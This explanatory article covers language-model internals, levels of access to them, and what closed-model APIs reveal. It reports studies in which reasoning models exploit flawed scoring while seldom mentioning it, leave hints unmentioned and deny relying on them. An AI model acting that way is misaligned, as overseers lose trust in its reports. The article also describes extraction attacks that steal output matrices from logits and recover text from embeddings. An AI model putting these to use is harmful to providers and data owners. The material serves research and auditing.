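# Access to Language Model Internals, and Why Most Work Uses Prompts

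## What lies inside a language model, and the levels of access to it

A large language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and computes a probability for every fragment that might come next. Software around the model builds a reply by repeatedly picking a fragment, appending it to the text and running the model again. In each run, the model uses its weights, the fixed numbers that training produced, to compute millions of intermediate numbers called *activations* (or hidden states) and then the probabilities. A person typing into a chat window sees none of the activations. A programmer who uses a closed model, one whose developer keeps the weights, gets text back through the developer's interface (API) and doesn't see them either. Someone who holds the weights can record every activation and change it while the model runs.

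A person's level of access limits which questions they can answer about a model. Most people who study or use language models work with prompts alone, and whether it is worth going further depends on what the internals are. One model with publicly known dimensions is enough to illustrate them.

Meta's Llama 3.3 70B is such a model. It is open-weight, meaning that anyone who accepts Meta's licence can download it. Meta's model card, *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct*, gives a release date of December 6, 2024, 70 billion parameters (another word for weights) and a maximum context of 128,000 tokens. The card omits the number of layers and their width, but a copy of the model's configuration file on Hugging Face, a site that distributes open-weight models, lists 80 layers and a width of 8,192. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the earlier Llama 3.1 models, gives the same figures in its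 70B column. It describes the design as a standard dense transformer, so the steps below also apply to many other models, though the sizes differ.

### From a prompt to the next token

Before a prompt such as "The bar closes at" reaches the neural network, a separate, fixed program called a tokenizer splits it into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. The tokenizer then replaces each token with its number in a vocabulary of 128,256 entries. Meta measured an average of 3.94 characters per token on a sample of English text. If each of the four words in this prompt is one token, the model receives five whole numbers, one for each word and one for a marker that the tokenizer puts at the start of the text.

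Each number selects a row of a large table. The row holds 8,192 numbers and is the token's *input embedding*. It doesn't depend on context, so "bar" gets the same row in a sentence about pubs as in one about metal. The prompt is now a grid of 5 × 8,192 numbers.

These five vectors are the starting values of the *residual stream*, a running vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. A layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and each of them takes a rescaled copy of the stream, computes an update of the same width, and adds it:

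h′ = h + Attention(Norm(h))

h″ = h′ + MLP(Norm(h′))

Here h is the stream as it enters the layer and h″ is the stream as it leaves. Norm divides a vector by its root-mean-square size and multiplies each entry by a learned factor. Each layer adds two updates, so the vector for "closes" after layer 40 is the input embedding of "closes" plus 80 updates. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) points out that the stream gives a direct path from the input to the output, with the layers reading from it and writing to it along the way.

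Attention is the part that moves information between tokens. Llama 3.3 70B has 64 attention heads in each layer. At every position each head computes a *query* of 128 numbers, which it compares with a *key* of 128 numbers from each position up to and including its own. The weight that position i gives to position j is

weight(i, j) = softmax over j ≤ i of (query_i · key_j / √128)

where softmax turns any list of scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. (Before the comparison the model rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions, which is how word order gets in.) The head then averages the *values*, a further 128 numbers per position, with these weights. The 64 results side by side make 8,192 numbers again, and one more matrix mixes them before they join the stream.

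The condition j ≤ i is the *causal mask*, which prevents any position from receiving information from a later one. Jørgensen and Hansen illustrate the effect with two sentences, "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". The activations at "bar" are the same in both sentences, through all 80 layers, because the text up to that point is the same. Only activations at later positions can reflect whether "bar" means a pub or a rod. This misleads people who record activations, since the obvious place to look for a word's meaning is the word itself.

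The MLP works on each position separately. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) gives the formula for models of the Llama type:

MLP(x) = W_down [SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x]

Two matrices each widen the vector from 8,192 to 28,672 numbers. The function SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)) leaves large positive values nearly unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero. The symbol ⊙ multiplies the two widened vectors entry by entry, and the last matrix brings the result back to 8,192 numbers.

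After layer 80, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by an output matrix. This gives one raw score, or *logit*, for each of the 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and some APIs return the logarithms of these, called *log-probabilities*. If one token's logit is higher than another's by 1, the model gives it e ≈ 2.7 times the probability. The software can take the most probable token or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. If it draws "midnight", it adds that word to the prompt as the sixth token and runs the model again.

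The table multiplies out the sizes for the five-token prompt.

| Object | Shape | Numbers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token numbers | 5 | 5 |
| Input embeddings | 5 × 8,192 | 40,960 |
| Residual stream after each layer | 80 × 5 × 8,192 | 3,276,800 |
| Attention weights | 80 layers × 64 heads × 5 × 5 | 128,000 |
| Keys and values | 2 × 80 × 5 × 8 × 128 | 819,200 |
| Widened vectors inside the MLPs | 80 × 5 × 28,672 | 11,468,800 |
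| Logits | 5 × 128,256 | 641,280 |
| Sampled token | 1 | 1 |

So more than 16 million numbers go into producing one word of output, and this list leaves some out, such as the queries. The number of layers and their width differ from model to model. The smallest model in Meta's Llama 3 paper has 32 layers of width 4,096 and the largest has 126 layers of width 16,384, so a vector recorded in one does not even have the right length for the other.

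### Weights, gradients and the key-value cache

The *weights* are the entries of all the matrices above, and they stay the same from prompt to prompt while the activations change. In Llama 3.3 70B, each layer has about 151 million weights in attention and 705 million in the MLP. The embedding table and the output matrix have about 1.05 billion each. The whole model has 70.6 billion weights, which take up 141 gigabytes at two bytes per weight.

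A *gradient* lists how fast a chosen result, such as the logit of "midnight", would change with each weight or each activation. Developers train models with gradients, and auditors use them to search for inputs that make a model fail. Computing them requires a pass backwards through the layers, which requires access to the weights.

The *key-value cache* (KV cache) holds the keys and values of all tokens so far. Because of the causal mask, a new token cannot alter anything at earlier positions, so the software computes each token's keys and values once and keeps them for the rest of the reply. In each layer of Llama 3.3 70B, the 64 heads share 8 sets of keys and values, with eight heads per set. Meta gives a smaller cache as one reason for this. The cache holds 163,840 numbers per token. At two bytes each, that is about 328 kilobytes per token, or about 42 gigabytes for a full context of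 128,000 tokens.

Activations and the KV cache normally vanish when the reply is done. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a paper on investigating AI systems after an incident, classes them among the most short-lived evidence and notes that operators rarely keep them. Someone who has the weights and the exact text can run the model again and recover the activations, apart from small rounding differences, but the text alone is not enough.

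### What people mean by "embedding"

The word "embedding" has at least three uses, which causes misunderstandings about access. An input embedding is the row that the model looks up for one token, as described above. A *text embedding* is a single vector for a whole passage, usually produced by a separate model that a company sells as a service for search and sorting. Many writers also use the word loosely for any hidden state.

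The loose use is easy to find in technical papers. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of how fast models can generate text, lists Llama 3 70B's width of 8,192 as "Embedding dim", although every layer has that width, not just the embedding table. *From Parameters to Performance* (2025) describes this width as the size of the hidden state. Meta's own paper uses "model dimension" in one place and "token representation dimension" in another.

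Only the activations inside a model's layers show how it processed a particular text. The "embeddings" offered in a developer's API documentation are almost certainly text embeddings, which do not show what the company's chat model computed while it answered. Input embeddings would not show this either, because a token has the same input embedding in every prompt.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

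Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, took their three main terms from security research and software testing:

- With black-box access a user designs inputs, sends them to the system and analyses the outputs.
- With grey-box access the user also gets a limited view of the inner workings. Their examples are input embeddings, the activations of inner neurons and sampling probabilities.
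- With white-box access the user has the full system, which includes weights, activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune the model, that is, to train it further on new examples.

They add two terms of their own. *De facto white-box* access lets a user run any process on the model indirectly, for instance through a special interface, but not copy its parameters. *Outside-the-box* access means information about how the developer built and deployed the system, such as source code, training data, documentation, and internal test results. The paper mainly argues that serious audits need white-box and outside-the-box access.

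By these definitions, an ordinary chat window gives black-box access, an API that returns log-probabilities gives grey-box access, and a downloaded copy of Llama 3.3 70B gives white-box access. A researcher with the downloaded copy can inspect all 70.6 billion weights but can't check what text produced them, because Meta's model card describes the training data only as "A new mix of publicly available online data".

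Grey-box is the vaguest of the terms, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge when they write of many shades of grey. An interface that returns five log-probabilities and one that returns the whole residual stream would both qualify. In their summary of techniques, they mark mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out a network's computation from its parts, as impossible with grey-box access, although they list inner activations among the things such access may include. They explain in the caption that grey-box access has many levels and that they highlight attacks based on sampling probabilities because these are a common example.

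Dehghantanha and Homayoun use "grey-box" to mean something almost entirely different from what Casper and colleagues mean. For them, it means having access to the "deployment surface": logs, the prompts in use, the documents the system searches, and records of its tool calls. Their running example is a financial advisory firm whose AI assistant, built on another company's model, begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. They call the firm's access grey-box because it can read all its logs and prompts, and they consider this the most common position in practice. Casper and colleagues would say that the firm has black-box access to the model plus some outside-the-box information, since none of this material comes from inside the network.

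Definitions of white-box access also differ on whether it includes training data. Dehghantanha and Homayoun include it, as does *Audit and Assurance of AI Algorithms* (2021), which covers algorithms in general. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) includes the training procedure and source code but typically not the data, and treats access to log-probabilities as a separate kind. Casper and colleagues exclude the data, procedure and code. A claim that somebody had "white-box access" to a model therefore means little until the reader knows which definition applies, and listing what the person could see and change (log-probabilities, activations at certain layers, gradients, weights, data) is safer than using a colour label.

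### What a prompt can and cannot touch

A prompt affects a model's internals more than the term "black-box" might suggest. Replacing "bar" with "shop" in the example changes the activations at that position and all later ones, in every layer. Only the activations at the start marker and "The" stay the same. A model's responses to instructions, examples and threats all come about through changes of this kind.

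But the user cannot see or set these activations. The user picks the tokens, and the weights determine everything computed from them. A prompt therefore cannot change one internal quantity while holding the others constant. A new word alters thousands of numbers in every layer at once, and if the answer changes too, the user cannot tell which of those numbers affected it.

Prompts also provide only a small share of the inputs a model can process. A prompt can put only 128,256 different vectors into a position at the bottom of the stream, one for each token, whereas someone with the weights can insert any vector of 8,192 numbers there or at a higher layer. Casper and colleagues discuss attacks that exploit this freedom. Gradient methods change an input in small steps, but text can change only by whole tokens, so an attacker who needs real text has to use approximations. An attacker who edits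 activations can follow the gradient directly, though the resulting attack may not correspond to any text a user could type. Casper and colleagues still consider such attacks useful for testing, because withstanding them gives stronger assurance about a model's worst-case behavior. Much of the evidence they cite for this link comes from vision models, so it is less certain for language models.

Jørgensen and Hansen compare prompting a model with editing its internals on one task, getting it to bring up a topic such as baseball. In the prompt, they tell the model to always work baseball into its responses. To edit the internals, they use a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to represent activations using a few active features out of many. They pick a feature that seems to stand for baseball and fix it at a high value at every token, without changing the instruction. Either method may produce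 a poem about baseball. The edit also tests whether the feature has the effect its label suggests, which is why they call it "a causal experiment".

### Which question needs which access

An example from Casper and colleagues shows how auditors need more access as their questions become more demanding. An auditor suspects a model of *sycophancy*, or pandering to its users' views, and wants to know whether it answers conservatives and liberals differently. The auditor naturally starts with prompts, sending the same question from a user who claims to be conservative and from one who claims to be liberal, then comparing the answers. A clear difference is direct evidence about the system people use, which *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* describes as the strength of black-box tests. Finding no difference is weaker evidence, because the next pair of prompts might show one.

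The auditor may also want to know how likely the model is to give a particular answer. With text alone, the auditor has to estimate this by repeated sampling. If the model outputs "yes" about half the time, 100 samples give the rate with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. When the answer is a single token, its log-probability gives the figure in one call. This is the probability of the token, not the probability that the answer is true. A split between "midnight" and "12" doesn't indicate uncertainty about the closing time, because both tokens refer to the same time.

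An auditor with access to activations can train a classifier to tell, from these internal vectors alone, which kind of user the model is dealing with. Casper and colleagues argue that if no classifier could do so, this would be stronger evidence against sycophancy than any set of sample answers. They are right in principle, but auditors will seldom get such a result. A model that has just processed the words "I am a conservative" very probably carries that information somewhere, if only to follow the conversation, and one classifier may fail because it was trained on the wrong layer. A classifier that succeeds shows that the information is present, but not that the answers depend on it. To find that out, the auditor has to change the representation and see whether the answers change.

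Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that a model has but does not normally show. Developers try to train harmful abilities away, but Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which further training on a small number of examples brought them back. This test does not strictly require having the weights, since OpenAI, for example, let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 through its API without showing them the parameters.

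In the table X stands for any behaviour, ability or concept of interest.

| Question | Least access needed | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the model do X? | Black-box: prompts and outputs | One output that shows X settles the question, though no number of outputs without X can rule it out. |
| How sure is it? | Grey-box: log-probabilities | They give in one call what a user with text alone must estimate from many samples. |
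| Where is X represented? | Grey-box, provided that it includes activations from several layers | Locating X means comparing the vectors themselves, layer by layer and token by token. |
| Does that representation cause the behaviour? | De facto white-box: the ability to edit activations during a run | The test has to change the representation while the prompt stays the same. |
| Can fine-tuning bring X out? | A fine-tuning service, or the weights | The weights must change, but the person who orders the training need not see them. |

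## What a closed model's interface reveals: text, probabilities and stated reasoning

A closed model's API always returns text. Depending on the provider, model and settings, it may also return log-probabilities for some tokens and a summary of the model's reasoning before the answer. Some providers have also let customers write the opening words of the model's reply (*prefill*) or train the model further on their own examples. All of these reveal something about the model without showing its activations, but fewer of them are available with the newest models than with earlier ones.

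### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer

OpenAI returns log-probabilities only when a model answers without reasoning first. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, as it stood on 25 November 2026, tells developers to remove the log-probability settings from any request whose reasoning effort is not "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have a "none" setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, the two most capable models in the guide, do not. The 3 September 2026 entry in OpenAI's *Changelog* confirms the restriction for Astra. The restriction is older than GPT-6. In the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* on OpenAI's forum, developers quote an error message that rejects log-probability requests to reasoning models.

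Anthropic has never offered log-probabilities in its public API. Its *Claude Platform release notes* for 22 September to 9 November 2026 list neither log-probabilities nor fine-tuning as a new feature.

Google's support for log-probabilities is less clear. Its guide *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* shows developers how to print each chosen token and its alternatives with their log-probabilities on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. According to the reference pages of LangChain, which makes software for building on language models, a request can ask for 1 to 20 candidates per position. But *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a post on Google's developer forum, reports that those two models returned none, although Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. Another user's post, *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models*, describes the feature being available on and off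 for almost a year. Both posts are customers' reports, and Google may have changed the feature since.

The table gives the date of the evidence in each cell. The Google entries for the last three rows are the oldest.

| Signal | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log-probabilities | None on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol; on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna only with reasoning off (25 Nov 2026) | None (9 Nov 2026) | Up to 20 candidates per position on some models; users report none on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash (2026) |
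| Prefill | No such feature in the GPT-6 guide (25 Nov 2026) | Error on Claude 4.6 and later (25 Nov 2026) | No dedicated feature (2025) |
| Chain of thought | Summary on request, never the raw text (4 June 2026, for GPT-5.5) | Summary on request, never the raw text (25 Nov 2026) | Summary on request (2025) |
| Fine-tuning | Active existing customers only, with no new jobs from 6 Jan 2027 (18 Nov 2026) | None on Anthropic's own API (9 Nov 2026) | On Vertex AI, for Gemini 2.5 models (2025) |

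Several of these entries record a withdrawal of access. OpenAI opened self-serve fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 in August 2023 and later reported that thousands of organisations had used it. On 7 May 2026 OpenAI closed the service to organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job, and on 2 July to those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027. Their existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models, which is due on 14 January 2027 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

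Prefill disappeared faster. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* still recommended it as a powerful technique for enforcing a format or keeping a character consistent. Every model from Claude 4.6 onwards rejects it, and Anthropic refers developers to the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. Auditors, who had their own uses for prefill, lost it too.

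Developers have also restricted access to the raw chain of thought. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, returned its reasoning in full, but the Claude 4 models released in May returned summaries. Google replaced Gemini's raw reasoning with summaries in its AI Studio the same month.

### Measuring a rate by repeated sampling

To estimate how often a model gives a particular answer, the user sends the same prompt n times, starting a new conversation each time, and counts. If a share p of the replies contain the answer, the standard error of that share is

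SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 30 "yes" answers in 100 samples, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100) ≈ 0.046, so the true rate probably lies between about 21% and 39%. Halving the error takes four times as many samples. If the answer never appears in 100 samples, the formula gives a misleading error of zero. An answer with a true rate of 3% would still be absent from 100 samples about one time in twenty, so the user can conclude only that the rate is below roughly 3%.

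Comparisons often need more samples than people expect. Suppose the auditor from the sycophancy example gets 30 "yes" answers in 100 from the conservative version of the prompt and 42 in 100 from the liberal one. The difference is 12 percentage points with a standard error of 6.7, so chance could explain it. With 400 samples of each and the same rates, the standard error would be 3.4 points, and the difference would be hard to attribute to chance.

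This can get expensive when the model reasons before it answers, because hidden reasoning is billed as output. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic launched on 9 November 2026, costs $40 per million output tokens. If each reply takes 1,000 tokens, those 800 samples cost $32 for one question and $32,000 for a test set of a thousand.

Providers also control how the software draws tokens. Anthropic's *Thinking* lists the company's newest models as rejecting any change to temperature, top_p or top_k, the settings that make sampling more or less random. On these models top_p stays at 0.99, so at each step the software keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to 99% and discards the rest. A token discarded at a given step can't appear there, however many samples the user draws. Sampling therefore measures the model's behaviour as Anthropic serves it, which is suitable for predicting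 what customers will see but not for learning what probability the model itself gives to something rare.

### Comparing two continuations by their log-probabilities

A log-probability replaces the count when the answer is a single token and the model answers directly. If the API gives −0.7 for "midnight" and −3.0 for "dawn" after the earlier prompt "The bar closes at", the difference is 2.3, so the model assigns "midnight" e^2.3 ≈ 10 times the probability of "dawn".

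For a continuation of several tokens, the log-probabilities add up, with each token conditional on the ones before it:

log P("half past two") = log P("half") + log P("past" | "half") + log P("two" | "half past")

If three tokens have natural log probabilities of −2.3, −0.2 and −1.5, the sum is −4.0 and the probability of the whole sequence is about 1.8%. Each additional token lowers the sum, so a long continuation nearly always has a lower probability than a short one. Linguists avoid this problem by using *minimal pairs*, sentences that differ in one place. To test whether a model has learned subject-verb agreement, they compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" after "The keys to the cabinet".

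Present-day APIs make this difficult. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes a setting that returns the log-probability of each token the model produced, plus up to five of the most likely alternatives at that position, a limit OpenAI later raised to 20. If "dawn" isn't on the list, the user learns only that it is less likely than the alternatives listed. The setting covers only output, so users can't submit a finished sentence for scoring, as they could with OpenAI's older completions interface.

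Reasoning models complicate things further. The probability that such a model answers "no" is an average over all the chains of thought it might write:

P(no) = Σ P(reasoning) × P(no | reasoning)

Suppose a reasoning model concludes "yes" in eight runs out of ten and "no" in the other two, and in each run the reasoning leaves little doubt about the answer. The log-probability of the answer token would then be near zero (a probability near 100%) every time, and only repeated sampling would reveal the 80–20 split. So the loss of log-probabilities on reasoning models matters less for this purpose than it first appears, although it still rules out minimal pairs.

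### Asking the model directly

The easiest method is to ask the model which of two sentences is better, or how confident it is. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting Is Not a Substitute for Probability Measurements in Large Language Models*, tested whether this gives the same result as reading the probabilities. They gave three Flan-T5 models from Google and three GPT-3 models from OpenAI tasks that ranged from predicting the next word to judging which of two sentences was grammatical. For each task, they measured the probabilities directly and also asked the model the question in several wordings. The direct measurements generally showed more linguistic knowledge than the answers did. The two methods also agreed less as the question moved further from next-word prediction.

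So a wrong answer to such a question doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge. In a dispute about grammar, for example, one research team asked several models whether each of 80 English sentences was grammatical and reported a bias towards "yes". *Language Models Align with Human Judgments on Key Grammatical Constructions* (Hu, Mahowald and colleagues, 2024) instead compared the probabilities of matched sentences from the same data, and the models did well.

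These models are old, and later ones answer questions about language much better. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) repeated the comparison on 21 open-weight models and found high accuracy with both methods. It then tested whether a model's answers predict its own probabilities better than those of a very similar model, and found no evidence that they do. A model may answer correctly because it has learned the grammar, as the similar model has, without using any information specific to itself. The accuracy gap that Hu and Levy found now matters little to users of closed models, but asking a model what it finds likely is still no substitute for measuring the probability.

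### Why providers limit logits

A full list of logits contains more than the probabilities of the next token. The logits z are the product of the fixed output matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and the final hidden state h:

z = W h

Suppose a toy model has a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens, and the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). If h = (2, 1), the logits are (2, 1, 3, 1). If h = (0, 3), they are (0, 3, 3, −3). For every prompt, the third logit equals the sum of the first two, and the fourth equals the first minus the second. Among any number of logit vectors, at most two are therefore linearly independent, the same as the model's width.

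The same holds at full size. Llama 3.3 70B produces 128,256 logits for each position, but all of these vectors lie in a space of at most 8,192 dimensions. Anyone who could see complete logit vectors for enough prompts could count the dimensions and read off the width. They could also recover W, up to a change of coordinates, because for any invertible matrix G

W h = (W G)(G⁻¹ h)

and the outputs cannot distinguish the two versions. (Log-probabilities differ from logits by a constant for each prompt, which adds one dimension at most.) With W in hand, they could solve for h itself in those coordinates. Complete logits would therefore amount to grey-box access to the activations at the top of the model, though to nothing in the layers below.

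*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) showed that this works on commercial systems, even though their APIs returned only a few log-probabilities at a time. For less than $20, Carlini and colleagues recovered the entire output matrix of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, with widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also determined the exact width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but did not publish it, and estimated that recovering its whole matrix would cost less than $2,000. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) used the same property to estimate the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo at around 4,096. Carlini and colleagues had warned the companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make the method harder to use.

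A model's width is a minor secret and one matrix is a small part of the model, so providers probably worry more about *distillation*, in which a competitor trains a new model to imitate an existing one. Probabilities for many tokens give the competitor more information per call than a single sampled token. Neither concern fully explains why GPT-6 Astra returns no log-probabilities when GPT-6 Luna returns some, and OpenAI documents the restriction without giving a reason.

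When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it hid the raw chain of thought from users. Its stated reasons included competitive advantage, user experience and its wish to monitor the reasoning.

### What customers see of the reasoning

Customers see Claude's thinking as summaries written by a different model, and Anthropic says that no setting returns the raw text. On the newest Claude models, the summary is off until the developer requests it. Several of these models may also refuse a prompt that tries to get the internal reasoning into the answer, under a category called "reasoning_extraction". OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, written for GPT-5.5, says that the company also provides summaries on request and withholds the raw reasoning tokens.

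Both companies can return the full reasoning in encrypted form. Developers cannot read it, but they can send it back on the next turn so that the model can continue from where it stopped. OpenAI also reports exactly how many reasoning tokens a reply used. A researcher can therefore learn, for example, that one wording of a question made the model reason for three times as long as another, but not what the extra reasoning contained.

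OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, by contrast, produce a readable chain of thought. The company's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes it as meant for analysis and safety research, and advises developers not to show it to end users.

### Does the stated reasoning mention what drove the answer?

Even the raw chain of thought is text that the model generates. The model reads it while writing the answer, so it affects the answer, but it may omit other influences. Researchers call a chain of thought *faithful* when it reflects what drove the answer, and they can test this without looking inside the model.

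In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested whether a model's chain of thought mentions what influenced its answer. They gave a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A, or an answer key hidden in the metadata. If the model switched to the hinted option, the hint had very probably caused the change, and they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. On average over six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model, in 39%. Claude's chains of thought were longer on average when they left out the hint (about 2,060 tokens) than when they mentioned it (about 1,440).

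In a second experiment, researchers trained models in six environments where a flaw in the scoring let a model earn full reward for a wrong answer. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six environments they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of their chains of thought.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. They asked models whether X is larger than Y and, separately, whether Y is larger than X. Some models answered "yes" to both and supported each answer with plausible arguments. GPT-4o mini did this on 13% of question pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on 0.04%.

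The same Claude model looks very unfaithful in one study and almost perfectly faithful in the other. The figures have different denominators. Chen and colleagues counted only answers that a hint had already changed, so their 25% doesn't measure how often Claude's reasoning misleads in ordinary use. Arcuschin and colleagues counted all pairs but could detect only open contradictions, so they would miss a bias that pushes both answers in a consistent direction.

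One objection to the hints is that a model can copy a hinted option without reasoning, so there is little reason for the hint to appear in its chain of thought. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) by making the hints hard enough that a model had to work through them to use them. The chains of thought then almost always revealed the hint. This is reassuring about elaborate plans, which a model can hardly carry out without writing something down, but much less so about simple biases.

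*Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning* (Walden, 2026) extended the design of Chen and colleagues by directly asking models to report unusual content in the prompt. The models still denied relying on hints that had demonstrably changed their answers.

These experiments used raw chains of thought. A customer of a current closed model can still add a hint and count changed answers, since that requires only text. But if a summary of the model's reasoning omits the hint, the customer can't tell whether the model or the summariser left it out.

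### Can a model report its own activations?

A model's statements about its internal state are harder to check than its reasoning, because the experimenter needs to know what the state was. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025), working at Anthropic, therefore inserted a known state into the model. He recorded the activations that a word produces, subtracted the average for other words, and added the resulting vector to the model's residual stream during an unrelated conversation. He then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injected thought before its own output could have revealed the concept.

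Claude Opus 4.1, among the best performers, succeeded in about 20% of trials, and only when he injected the vector about two-thirds of the way up the layers and at a suitable strength. The model did not detect vectors that were too weak, and vectors that were too strong garbled its output. In control trials without an injection, it did not claim to notice anything, so the 20% is unlikely to be lucky guessing. But the model still missed most of the injections, even with the layer and strength chosen to suit it.

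In another experiment, Lindsey prefilled the model's reply with an out-of-place word and asked whether it had meant to write that. Normally the model said the word was an accident. When he also injected the matching concept into the activations from before the word, the model more often accepted the word as intended and sometimes made up a reason for it. The model was apparently checking its earlier activations, so altering them could make it answer incorrectly.

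Researchers have since repeated the injection test on open-weight models. *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that large models can often detect that something is wrong without reliably identifying the concept, and that their wrong guesses tend to be common, concrete words such as "apple". This suggests that part of what looks like introspection is the model detecting something unusual and then guessing what it is.

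In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected concepts into the earlier context of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The model's sampled replies were denials that anything had happened, but when the researchers converted the activations of intermediate layers into token scores, they found a clear signal of detection that faded in the last few layers. Giving the model an accurate account of how introspection might work in a network like itself raised its sensitivity to injections from under 1% to nearly 40%, with few extra false alarms. The rate of correct self-reports thus depends heavily on the wording of the prompt, and a model's denial is weak evidence that there was nothing to report.

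All of these tests rely on writing to the model's activations, which no public API from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google allows. Customers can ask a closed model what is going on inside it, but they can't check the answer against a state they injected.

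## Embedding services and how their vectors differ from a chat model's activations

Providers that don't give customers access to a chat model's activations often sell text embeddings, with one vector for each passage. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small returns 1,536 numbers and Mistral's mistral-embed returns 1,024, regardless of the passage's length. These vectors retain a surprising amount of the text, but they cannot replace the chat model's activations.

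### From a passage to one vector

An embedding model begins as an ordinary transformer. Many are built on older encoders such as BERT, in which each token can draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones. Others adapt a language model of the kind used for chat. Running the network gives one vector per token, and the embedding model then *pools* these into one, often by averaging:

e = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T) / T

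Here h₁ to h_T are the last-layer vectors of the T tokens. Some models use the vector of one chosen token instead.

A plain language model's averages are a poor guide to meaning, so developers add *contrastive* training, a combination that *ctELM* (2026), a paper on embeddings of clinical trials, traces back to 2019. They collect pairs of related passages, such as a question and its answer, and adjust the weights so that the two vectors of a pair move together while those of unrelated passages move apart. For a question q whose answer is passage p₁ among n candidates, a common loss is

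loss = −log [ exp(cos(q, p₁)/τ) / Σᵢ exp(cos(q, pᵢ)/τ) ]

where τ is a small constant and cos is the *cosine similarity*, the dot product of two vectors divided by their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Suppose a toy model with three dimensions gives these vectors, all of length 5:

- a = (3, 4, 0) for "When does the bar close?"
- b = (4, 3, 0) for "The pub shuts at midnight"
- c = (0, 3, 4) for "The bar is made of metal"

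Then cos(a, b) = (12 + 12 + 0)/25 = 0.96 and cos(a, c) = (0 + 12 + 0)/25 = 0.48. A search for a would rank b first, even though a shares the word "bar" with c, not b.

### What the vector leaves out

Text embeddings are good for finding similar passages, sorting thousands of replies into groups, and training classifiers that need little compute. The auditor from the sycophancy example could embed a model's replies to conservatives and liberals and check whether a classifier can tell the two sets apart. If it can, the replies differ.

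A text embedding depends only on the text, so embedding a chat model's answers would not explain why they differ. Suppose the model answers "midnight" twice, once from memory and once because of a hint in the prompt. The activations that led to the answer are different, but the embedding of "midnight" is the same both times, so no analysis of the embeddings can separate the two cases, however good the embedding model is.

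The vector also has no layer or token position, so a researcher can't use it to find where in the chat model a concept appears. They can't edit the vector and insert it into the chat model either, because its length and coordinates differ from those of the model's residual stream. These limits remain when a developer builds the embedding model from a chat model, because contrastive training changes the weights.

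### Recovering the text from its embedding

Many companies store embeddings with an outside database service and keep the text themselves, on the assumption that the vectors don't reveal it. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, showed that this assumption is wrong for short passages. Their method, Vec2Text, works as follows:

1. A model trained on pairs of texts and vectors guesses a text from the target vector.
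2. The attacker embeds the guess with the same embedding model that produced the target.
3. A second model takes the guess, both vectors and the difference between them, and writes a corrected text.
4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 up to 50 times.

For a sentence about the German artist Nabo Gass, the first guess had the wrong birth date and town, and the fourth correction matched the original exactly. Without the repeated embedding, a version of the method recovered 4.2% of texts exactly after 50 rounds, compared with 52.0% with it. An attacker therefore needs to query the embedding model, which for a commercial service only requires an account.

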